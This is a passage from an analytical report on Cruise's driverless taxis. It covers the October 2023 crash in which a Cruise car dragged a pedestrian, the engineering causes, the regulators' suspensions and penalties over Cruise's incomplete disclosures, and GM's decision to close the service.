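Cruise could repair a fault within days of finding it, and the federal regulator accepted that one kind of failure had become rarer. The filings contain much less about whether the repairs helped the cars handle new situations. The best clue is that the same part of the software kept failing in different ways. It misjudged a speeding Prius in June 2022, a bendy bus in March 2023, and cyclists or vehicles close behind the car between 2021 and 2023.

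The August 2023 collision with a fire engine was especially similar to the one on Geary Boulevard. In both, a Cruise car at a junction met a vehicle whose lane didn't reliably show where it was going. The Prius was in a turning lane, and the fire engine was in the oncoming lane. Cruise had written that its July 2022 update improved prediction in conditions similar to those of the Geary Boulevard crash. It said its software had trouble predicting the fire engine's path in the collision thirteen months after that update.

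This suggests that the repair did not help much in other situations, but the comparison is limited because a fire engine with its siren on behaves differently from a speeding Prius, and the view at the junction was different too. The bus crash is weaker evidence of this, because it was caused by code added after the 2022 repair.

Recall filings also leave out most of the unfamiliar situations that the cars handled badly. Cruise filed no recall over fire hoses, caution tape or fallen trolleybus wires. NHTSA investigated both stalled cars and hard braking, but the recall that closed the case covered only the braking. The filings leave out successes too. If the July 2022 update helped a car avoid a crash by waiting for a lorry that went straight on from a turning lane, Cruise had nothing to report.

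## The crash of 2 October 2023, step by step

One unfamiliar situation did lead to a recall, and the public record of it is detailed to fractions of a second. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

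Most of the technical detail comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, but blacked out large parts of the analysis as confidential. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford, described Exponent as known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined both reports into a single timeline and recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best possible light. If they do, the findings that embarrass the company are the most believable.

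The car behaved as its engineers had designed it to. Exponent found no broken sensor and no instance of the software failing to run as written. Staff had recalibrated one of the car's cameras that morning, and it had passed its tests.

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the lane nearer the kerb. The light turned green about ten seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman. The table gives times relative to that impact.

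| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| –7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal | 5.5 mph |
| –5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| –4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | – |
| –4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | about 15 mph |
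| –2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| –1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| –0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| –0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision | – |
| –0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
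| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

### Whether the car could have missed her

The Cruise car had been correctly tracking the woman for more than half a minute, and had also been tracking the Nissan. About 4.8 seconds before impact, it had good predictions of where both were going, and those predictions put them in the same place. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's own path and, according to Exponent, did not check whether they might hit each other. Neither was predicted to cross the car's path, so it kept accelerating.

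A human driver who sees a cyclist heading for an opening car door in the next lane will probably slow down in case the cyclist falls into the driver's path, without needing to work out where he will land. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right in its lane 4.6 seconds before impact. Koopman thinks the woman's presence may have been the reason. If so, the software allowed for her standing nearby but not for the danger that she was about to be hit.

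Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed a few seconds earlier, while the woman was walking across its lane. It sped up because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but the acceleration left the car less time to react when she came back. Koopman argues that it may also have broken a California law requiring drivers to take due care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Cruise could have contested this, because the law also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe.

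In a blog post about the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* went further, saying that, according to the report, the car could not have predicted the accident. Exponent was more careful. It concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable", and it listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

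Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if the software had ordered full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in the lane about 21 feet ahead. To miss her by reacting to her landing, the software would have had to respond instantly, but it took about half a second. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, accepts that some delay may be unavoidable in a real system but says that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

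Exponent did not calculate how much an earlier brake command would have reduced the impact speed. Its figures for braking time and distance allow an estimate, and calculations using them reproduce the car's actual drop from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. If the brake command had come a quarter of a second after the pedestrian landed, the car would have hit her at an estimated 13 mph, with less than half the energy of the actual impact.

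Koopman sees the crash as more evidence about the trade-off between false alarms and late braking. Nobody has shown that Cruise's 2023 updates to reduce hard braking delayed the car's response on 2 October.

The car would have had a much better chance of avoiding her if it had reacted to the first collision, which happened 2.9 seconds before it hit her, when it was about 75 feet from the point of impact. If the software had taken half a second to respond and then braked at 0.3g, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, the car would have stopped in less than 50 feet. Exponent stated that the collision might have been unavoidable "even if the ADS had reacted" to the first one. That is hard to reconcile with this stopping distance or with Exponent's own deadline of 0.78 seconds, and the published version of its report doesn't resolve the conflict.

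Exponent's comparison with human drivers has a similar problem. It assumed that a driver typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, longer than the 2.9 seconds available, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But the car took 2.9 seconds to reach her with almost no braking, and a braking car would have taken longer. By Exponent's own deadline, a driver who started braking within about 2.1 seconds of the first collision would have stopped in time.

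So a quick human driver could have avoided her, while most drivers in Exponent's range would still have hit her, some at a lower speed. The conclusion about a typical driver still holds, but a typical driver is a low standard for a machine. Koopman notes that companies often promote driverless cars by citing their all-round sensors and fast reactions. He complains that Exponent kept switching its standard of comparison between a machine confident enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian and a human who could not have reacted in time.

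### Why the car moved off again

After a crash, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was, then either made an emergency stop and kept the car there or pulled over into the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was involved. In this crash, the car had hit the woman with its front bumper, but the software recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe, so it chose to pull over.

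The software estimated the location of an impact from where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. It had begun to lose track of the woman intermittently soon after the Nissan hit her. By the time the Cruise car reached her, she was so low and so close that the lidars used for tracking could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

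The software also had trouble recognising her as a pedestrian, and last classified her as one 0.3 seconds before impact. Exponent found that this made no difference to what happened next. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. It would still have pulled over if it had classified her correctly but had her in the wrong place.

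A map error contributed to the pullover. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane between it and the kerb, so it was already where the pullover was meant to take it. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, and the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was, even though it had misclassified the impact.

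The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of an internal meeting, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block. Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

The car had several signs that something was wrong. Its anti-lock brakes had activated when the wheel ran over the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Two seconds into the pullover, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car finally stopped because the software detected a mismatch between its wheel speeds and treated it as a mechanical problem. Exponent called this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the stopping mode was designed to slow the car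 gradually, and the car took another three seconds to come to rest.

Remote staff could not have stopped the car from starting to pull over. They connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian, and their video seems to have been slightly delayed. One of them later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their advice, even if that meant blocking a lane.

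Although Cruise was its client, Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What more driving could have taught it

The failures on 2 October had different causes, and more driving data would have helped with only some of them.

| Failure | How far more driving data could have helped | What a design change could have done |
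|---|---|---|
| The car did not anticipate the first collision | Little, because its predicted paths already showed the danger | Slow the car when other road users nearby may collide |
| It lost track of the woman | Somewhat, if the data included people falling or lying in the road | Treat a pedestrian lost from view as still nearby |
| It recorded a side impact | Little, because the lidars could hardly see her | Check the cameras and wheel sensors as well |
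| The map had the lane edge wrong | Probably a lot, if anyone had compared the map with recordings | Keep the car still after hitting a person, whatever the map shows |
| It moved before remote staff could judge | Not at all | Make the car wait for them |

The map error is the one most likely to be corrected through ordinary driving. Cruise's cars had been working in San Francisco for years, and a lane edge is there on every trip, so Cruise probably had the data to correct the map. But the recordings were useful only if a person or program checked the map against them, and the error remained.

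Better tracking would have required recordings of much rarer events. Cruise's fleet had presumably recorded few or no cases of a person tumbling off the roof of a car, and Koopman infers that the software had never been trained on legs sticking out from under the vehicle. Error mining would not have found such examples, because it depended on tracking the person throughout. Engineers could have staged the situation with dummies or simulated it, but they would first have had to think of it.

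Some of Cruise's staff seem to have thought such a crash too far-fetched to plan for. Quinn Emanuel's report records the phrases "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" from discussions after the crash about whether the car could have been expected to track the pedestrian. Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. He recommends hazard analysis, in which engineers list dangerous situations in advance and decide how the car should respond to each. They can decide what the car should do if someone is hit nearby, or may be underneath it, without predicting exactly how a person will fall.

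The pullover rule shows the difference most clearly. Cruise had the new software ready within a month of the crash, so a better rule was not hard to write. But another million miles of ordinary driving would not have changed the old rule, because it took effect only after a collision, and only a collision like this one would have revealed the problem.

It is uncertain why Cruise chose that rule. Koopman conjectures that the company "possibly" programmed quick pullovers in response to public criticism of cars that blocked the street. Cruise said in its recall report that the manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks "and other disruption", which fits this idea. The dates fit it less well, because the recall covered software going back to 26 October 2021, before the first driverless ride and months before San Francisco noticed a rise in emergency calls about the cars. Cruise may have changed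 the rule later, under pressure, but it has published nothing to show that it did.

### How rare is rare enough

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Three days later, Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) said the crash raised the question of whether such cars could handle the unexpected as well as people do.

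He may well have been right that it was rare. Koopman objects that the most serious harm on the road comes from rare events, which is why safety statistics count deaths per 100 million miles. A developer therefore has to expect severe events that nobody planned for, including those another driver starts. A human driver had hit the woman first, but that did not explain why the Cruise car dragged her.

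Koopman also concludes that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. He argues that a safety driver could have stopped the dragging and might have slowed down before the first impact. The claim about the dragging is convincing, because the car took seven seconds from moving off to its final stop, and an attentive driver who had just felt the wheel go over something would probably already have had a foot on the brake. The claim about the first impact is weaker, because Exponent's reaction times suggest that many attentive drivers would have hit the pedestrian.

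Whether Cruise removed the drivers too early overall depends on what one thinks it should have had to show first. If a good average record was enough, one terrible crash in millions of miles is only weak evidence that it acted too soon. Koopman wanted the company to deal with serious foreseeable hazards before removing the drivers, and he regarded the blocked fire engines as ample warning that it wasn't ready. His standard is more useful here, because Cruise had driven too few miles for its average record to show much about severe injuries.

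On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. It estimated that, without a repair, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to produce the estimate, but the recall filing doesn't include the calculation.

The higher rate in that range fits what happened better. Cruise's driverless cars had covered roughly 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such event over that distance was about 39 per cent at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent at one per 100 million. A single crash can't rule out either rate, and people tend to calculate such rates only after the event has happened, which makes bad luck look more common than it is.

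Even the lower rate would have mattered for a large service. In 2023 the fleet was driving about 5 million driverless miles a year, so Cruise could have expected an event like this every two to 20 years. With ten times as many cars on similar streets, it could have expected one every ten weeks to two years.

Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Engineers could replay the crash, so this is good evidence that the software fixed the fault in that one case. It would have been far harder to confirm on the road that the rate of such events had fallen. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such an event to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 10 million miles. If the old rate was one in 100 million miles, it would have needed 300 million.

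Those distances are about six and 60 times the total that Cruise's driverless cars had driven. At the 2023 pace, the test would have taken six to 60 years, with no further changes to the relevant software.

The test never began, because Cruise's driverless cars never returned to service. Cruise installed the update in its supervised cars and promised to add it to the driverless ones before their return. Supervised miles would have been a poor substitute, because a safety driver would probably have intervened before the software's response had any effect.

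The recall also addressed only some of what had gone wrong. It changed how the car responded after a collision. The filing contains nothing about making the car slow down when other road users nearby are about to collide, although slowing down was the car's best chance of missing the woman altogether. In January 2024 Cruise wrote that it had updated its software to address "the underlying issues", but did not specify which ones.

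### The pedestrian investigation

On 16 October 2023, after this crash and three other incidents, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars were taking enough care around pedestrians. That question was much broader than what a car should do after hitting someone.

According to NHTSA's closing summary, Cruise identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, and three caused an injury. NHTSA found that in all five the Cruise car had taken avoiding action but could not avoid the collision. The five must include the October crash, when the car's avoiding action slowed it by half a mile per hour before impact.

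The three injuries are hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's report, which repeated Cruise's statement that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. The two counts may cover different kinds of driving or use different definitions of injury.

NHTSA closed the case on 14 January 2025, saying that the recall was meant to fix the cars' behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had stopped operating, so none of its software was still driving on public roads. These reasons leave open the question the agency had set out to investigate. It published no mileage to go with the 1,113 conflicts and didn't break them down by date or software version, so there is no way to tell from the figures whether Cruise's cars had become more careful around pedestrians as they drove.

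## How regulators responded and why GM closed the service

NHTSA could press for recalls, but California decided whether Cruise could run driverless cars on the state's streets. Less than eight weeks before the crash, the CPUC had approved everything Cruise asked for, under rules that did not tie approval to the cars' driving record.

### The vote of 10 August 2023

The commissioners voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour, anywhere in San Francisco. Cruise could already offer free rides without a safety driver at all hours, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The city objected because it expected fares to bring many more cars. According to a motion filed by San Francisco (2023), Vogt had told investors in July that the fleet of 390 would grow several times over within six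 months, and that San Francisco could absorb several thousand cars.

San Francisco's transport agencies wanted the commission to set readiness standards and to publish the results for 30 days before any expansion. They also asked it to keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads during rush hour, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. Thirty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support of Cruise, including groups representing blind people.

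CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) explains why the commission turned the city down. The commission's rules, adopted in 2020, required a complete and reasonable plan for passenger safety but set no minimum for past performance. The commission also declined to cap the fleet, because the DMV was responsible for deciding whether the cars could drive safely. It found the blocked fire engines and buses concerning, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its findings.

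The city had also calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury collisions far more often than human drivers. The commission rejected this calculation because it used only six months of data, covering an estimated 790,000 miles, and compared city driving with a national average. Both objections are sound. The commission then described Cruise's safety record as good, partly because the company had reported only five collisions under its paid permit since June 2022, none with injuries, but that sample is also too small to show much.

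The data were too thin to show whether the service was safe or dangerous, so the result depended on who had to prove their case, which was the city. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who voted no, said that the commission lacked the information to judge how the cars affected first responders, and that no state or federal rule required the companies to report incidents involving first responders. The majority agreed that minor incidents and near misses might give early warning of serious ones, but left it to later rules to require better data.

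On 16 August San Francisco asked the commission to suspend its approval. By then, the public and city employees had reported more than 600 incidents involving driverless cars from all companies. In one, on 17 May, a Cruise car drove into a construction zone and stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of it. The car then went round the block and returned to the site twice.

The car's software could not change between visits, but a quick map update could have kept it from returning. Either nobody sent one in time or the update did not work.

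### From half the fleet to none

The DMV acted before the commission had dealt with the motion. The day after the collision with a fire engine on 17 August, which injured the Cruise car's passenger, the department told the company to halve its active fleet in the city. Cruise could run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while the DMV investigated. Hull (2023) reported this as an order. In a statement quoted by Mission Local, the DMV said it had requested the cut and Cruise had agreed. The department added that it could suspend the permits.

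Any fall in complaints that September could have come from the smaller fleet alone.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It gave two grounds for each suspension, one about the cars and one about the company's conduct.

| Permit | Safety ground | Ground concerning the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The cars' performance showed that they were not safe for the public's operation | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
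| Driverless testing | Public safety required an immediate stop | An act or omission had made the testing an unreasonable risk |

In its order on the testing permit, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the car had increased the risk of further injury by pulling forward with the woman underneath. The DMV said this indicated that Cruise's cars might not be able to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. The car had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV thought the test cars might have the same weakness.

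The DMV inferred this from a single crash, and its order contains no crash rate. The inference is stronger than it would be for human drivers because Cruise's cars shared their software. Three weeks earlier, Vogt had looked at the same crash and decided to keep the cars driving because their overall record was good, whereas the DMV based its decision on the one fault it now knew about.

The department's other ground was that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting on 3 October, which the department said hindered its ability to evaluate the cars in time. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise confirmed the car had tried to pull over but said it had shown the department the full video.

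Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. To get its permits back, Cruise had to tell the DMV the root cause of the crash, describe the changes it had made, and demonstrate how it had tested them. It also had to explain how it had changed its hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and why it had not shared the complete video at first. The DMV wanted proof that Cruise had fixed the fault and improved its design process, but it did not ask Cruise to show that its crash rate had fallen.

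The suspension also ended Cruise's paid service automatically, because the CPUC's authorisation depended on the DMV's permit. The suspension applied only in California, but Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in other states a few days later.

### Who was told what on 3 October

The fullest account of that day is Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They did not interview anyone from the DMV or the other agencies, so the report's account of the regulators' side comes mainly from written orders and from what Cruise's staff remembered or noted down. The lawyers were still reviewing documents when they published the report, and they did not assess whether the cars were safe.

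Cruise and GM were both clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the report on Cruise's response to the crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but disclosed nothing about GM's.

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in an internal chat channel of 77 employees that the car had driven on after stopping. Executives discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, and the 45-second video showing it was available to staff by 6:28. Cruise then briefed officials one group at a time.

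| Time | Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | Whether the dragging came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | Full video, with connection trouble | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, which cut out | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Nothing | No |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Full video file | Shown, but not pointed out |
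| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Written crash report | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without trouble | Yes, because officials asked |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Wood presented from home, and his internet connection kept failing. At the NHTSA meeting, the video froze or went blank. According to at least two people present, he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it.

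Cruise staff knew that the car's second movement had been left out. In their notes preparing for that meeting, they called it the "biggest issue candidly" and had an answer ready in case anyone asked. During the meeting, people agreed that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. They were probably talking about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise explained that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

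It remains uncertain how much of the video the California DMV saw. The DMV says the footage it was shown ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, though some weren't sure how much the officials could see. A forensic check showed that Wood had the full version on his computer and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but could not establish which file he played.

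Ten days later, when Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras, an official objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. They may have seen the full video, which used nine cameras, but according to notes on the report by the writer Dan Luu, a 12-second clip prepared that night also had nine views, and the meeting's agenda linked to it. The clip stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman, so it doesn't fit the DMV's account either. A full video that froze partway would fit both sides' recollections reasonably well, and Quinn Emanuel thought something like this was most likely.

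The lawyers considered the question of the video irrelevant because Cruise indisputably never told the DMV that its car had dragged someone. They found poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no evidence of a plan to deceive. Their best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that afternoon and played it repeatedly for city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

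The lack of a plan to mislead officials does not excuse the employees who realised that the officials had missed the dragging. One employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that they were lucky nobody had asked, and another remembered hearing "we dodged a bullet". These accounts are second-hand, but they agree with the written messages about NHTSA. Cruise had several chances that day to phone the officials and tell them.

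Cruise treated reporters worse, showing them a video that ended at the impact. It was still telling them that the car had immediately come to a complete stop hours after senior staff knew it had moved again. The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a city politician about it. Smith thinks the "undeniably egregious" part of the affair was that Cruise misled the public.

When the chief operating officer reported that morning that the car had moved again, Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. In a message reproduced by Luu, he said the result "might be quite powerful". The simulation was apparently not meant to find the fault. It might have shown that a Cruise car would have braked for the woman, but it could not have shown why the real one drove on, which Cruise's engineers were investigating separately.

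### The penalties

Cruise paid three penalties, all for what it had told officials, not for how its car had driven.

| Authority | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information and misleading public comments |
| NHTSA | 30 September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors in San Francisco | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to a federal investigation |

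The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding the full facts for 15 days. Its analyst said a Cruise employee had not mentioned the dragging by phone or offered a video. The employee insisted he had offered one, and internal messages from before the dispute partly support him. In January 2024 Cruise proposed to pay $75,000 and to report more about collisions and minimal risk conditions. The final settlement was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

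NHTSA's case concerned Cruise's written reports. Under the agency's Standing General Order, Cruise had to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging. A deputy general counsel who did know was among those responsible for approving the draft. In its update after ten days, Cruise reported nothing new. It added the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM urged it to be more complete.

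Under the consent order, NHTSA gave Cruise 30 days to pay and recorded that the company had checked all its earlier crash reports and amended four that needed more detail about what the automated system did. Cruise also had to submit a plan for better compliance, according to Newsday. Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) adds that the company had to report regularly on its operations and meet the agency every quarter. These reports might have given NHTSA a continuous view of the fleet, but GM ended the service about ten weeks after the order.

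In the criminal case, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge and drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding of no intent to mislead, although the law firm had made that finding ten months earlier and called it provisional.

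The three penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly 0.2 per cent of what GM later expected to save in a single year by closing the service. GM is therefore very unlikely to have closed it because of the fines themselves.

### How the regulators' tools affected learning

Crash reports can alert a regulator to a fault that the company has overlooked or played down, but only if they describe what the car did. Cruise's first two reports of the October crash did not mention that the car had pulled forward, which was the fault Cruise could most easily fix. Anyone who relied on those reports would have concluded that a human driver was at fault and that the second impact was bad luck.

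Thirty-one Cruise crashes from the summer of 2023 appeared in NHTSA's records but not in the California DMV's. Cruise's reading of the state's rules may explain the gap. The company believed that it had to send the DMV a narrative report only for cars on a testing permit, and it filed none for the October crash because that car was on a deployment permit. As Cruise moved from testing to commercial service, the public could have seen fewer collision reports even if the number of collisions stayed the same.

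Recalls added to the public record of faults and repairs, but the suspension and Cruise's own decision to stop driverless operations elsewhere ended the collection of evidence from driverless miles.

If the fleet had kept up its 2023 pace of about 5 million driverless miles a year, it would have driven about 5.7 million more between the suspension and GM's decision. That would have been far too few miles to measure how often deaths or draggings occur, but perhaps enough to detect a 30 per cent fall in ordinary collisions. The suspension therefore probably took away the public's best chance to find out whether Cruise's later software drove better.

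This is a weak argument against the suspension. The DMV had learned from someone other than Cruise that every driverless car had a dangerous fault, and it had no reason to trust the company's word about other faults. Pedestrians had not agreed to be put at risk so that the comparison could be completed. The department might have allowed a small driverless fleet back once Cruise had demonstrated the repair, with public figures for each software release. Its reinstatement questions could have led to a similar arrangement, but Cruise never regained the permits.

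### Why GM stopped paying

After the crash, Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its staff in December. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings to regulators also left. GM still kept funding Cruise at first, and put in another $850 million in June 2024. By then, Cruise had begun driving again with safety drivers.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected the closure to save more than $1 billion a year. Mary Barra, its chief executive, said that running a taxi fleet was not GM's core business. The company would instead work on driver assistance and automated driving for cars that people buy.

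Cost is a convincing explanation for the closure. If Cruise had made $1 of profit per driverless mile before research and other fixed expenses, it would have had to drive a billion miles a year, 200 times its 2023 pace, to cover $1 billion of those expenses. The cars would have needed to be much cheaper, much more numerous, or both. GM had also shelved the Origin, a purpose-built taxi with no steering wheel that was supposed to make large fleets affordable.

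Lost trust added to Cruise's losses. Each month without permits cost money and brought in almost no fares, while Waymo continued to carry passengers. But the suspension was probably not the only reason GM closed the service, because GM put in another $850 million after it. GM may have called the closure a change of strategy partly to make a retreat look respectable, since it had known for eight years that taxis were not its core business.

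Weak technology is the possible explanation for the closure that is most relevant to whether the cars improved with use, but it is also the hardest to assess. At the end of 2024, Cruise was still not carrying passengers without a safety operator. Its engineers may have doubted the software, or its managers may just have become more careful after the crash. GM did not publish the test results that would show which was true.

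The closure would be weak evidence about whether Cruise's software was improving, even if GM's stated reasons were incomplete. A company may close a service with good technology because it costs too much, or keep one with poor technology running for years because it can afford to. Suppose, for illustration, that GM had a 60 per cent chance of closing Cruise if the software was improving steadily, because of the cost, and an 80 per cent chance if it had stalled. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after the closure, be about 57 per cent confident that the software had stalled (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

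### What GM kept

In February 2025 Cruise laid off about half of its remaining staff. GM took in much of the rest, mainly engineers, and had them work with the team behind Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. With Super Cruise, drivers can take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads but must keep watching the road.

In October 2025, GM announced that it would sell an "eyes-off" system from 2028, first in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Drivers could look away from the road while the system was in control. GM said it would draw on Cruise's AI models and simulation tools, and on experience from more than 5 million driverless miles.

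Cruise's recordings and tests may well save GM years of work, especially in training software to recognise people, vehicles and road works. But GM planned to begin on motorways, which have few pedestrians, no unprotected left turns and much higher speeds. A model trained to anticipate U-turns in San Francisco has had limited training in judging debris from a lorry's tyre at 70 mph. The eyes-off system will also use new sensors, new software and data from Super Cruise, so its crash record will not measure how much Cruise's cars had learned.

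### What companies must report now

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that sends someone to the hospital. They report lesser crashes involving automated systems monthly, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. This threshold excludes many trivial bumps that made the old counts hard to interpret, but also some minor contacts that might have revealed a fault early.

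The federal order still applies only to crashes. If a driverless car blocks a fire engine for half an hour without a crash, the company does not have to report it to NHTSA. Companies also still do not have to report their mileage to the agency.

California has moved the other way. If the DMV publishes the new figures on mileage and stuck vehicles by month and place, outsiders will be able to calculate stoppages per mile, which they could not do reliably in 2023. They will still struggle to link a change in the rate to a particular software release unless the companies also give the release dates.

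The state has also dealt with several of the fire department's complaints. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, driverless cars must have a two-way voice link between people at the scene and remote staff, and companies must keep an emergency telephone line open. The DMV's regulations give staff 30 seconds to answer. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. This creates a record of the violation, whereas police previously had nobody to ticket.

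Emergency officials can now also send a company an electronic boundary around an incident. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This should protect firefighters better than waiting for software that recognises every hose and fallen wire. But if reports of interference at fire scenes fall, the only reason may be that the cars are no longer there.

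## Whether other driverless fleets improved

Cruise's driverless cars covered about 5 million miles, too few to show whether they were getting safer. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

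Waymo passed a million driverless miles in January 2023, a month before Cruise. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 20 contacts of any kind, including one with a plastic sign blown over by the wind, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. Nobody reported an injury. Cruise had 36 collisions and one reported injury over its first million miles.

The comparison is rough because Waymo drove partly in Phoenix, while Cruise drove almost entirely in San Francisco. But Waymo drove around the clock and Cruise mostly at night, when the streets are emptier. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars encountered 65 per cent fewer pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer cyclists late at night.

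### A low rate that hardly moved

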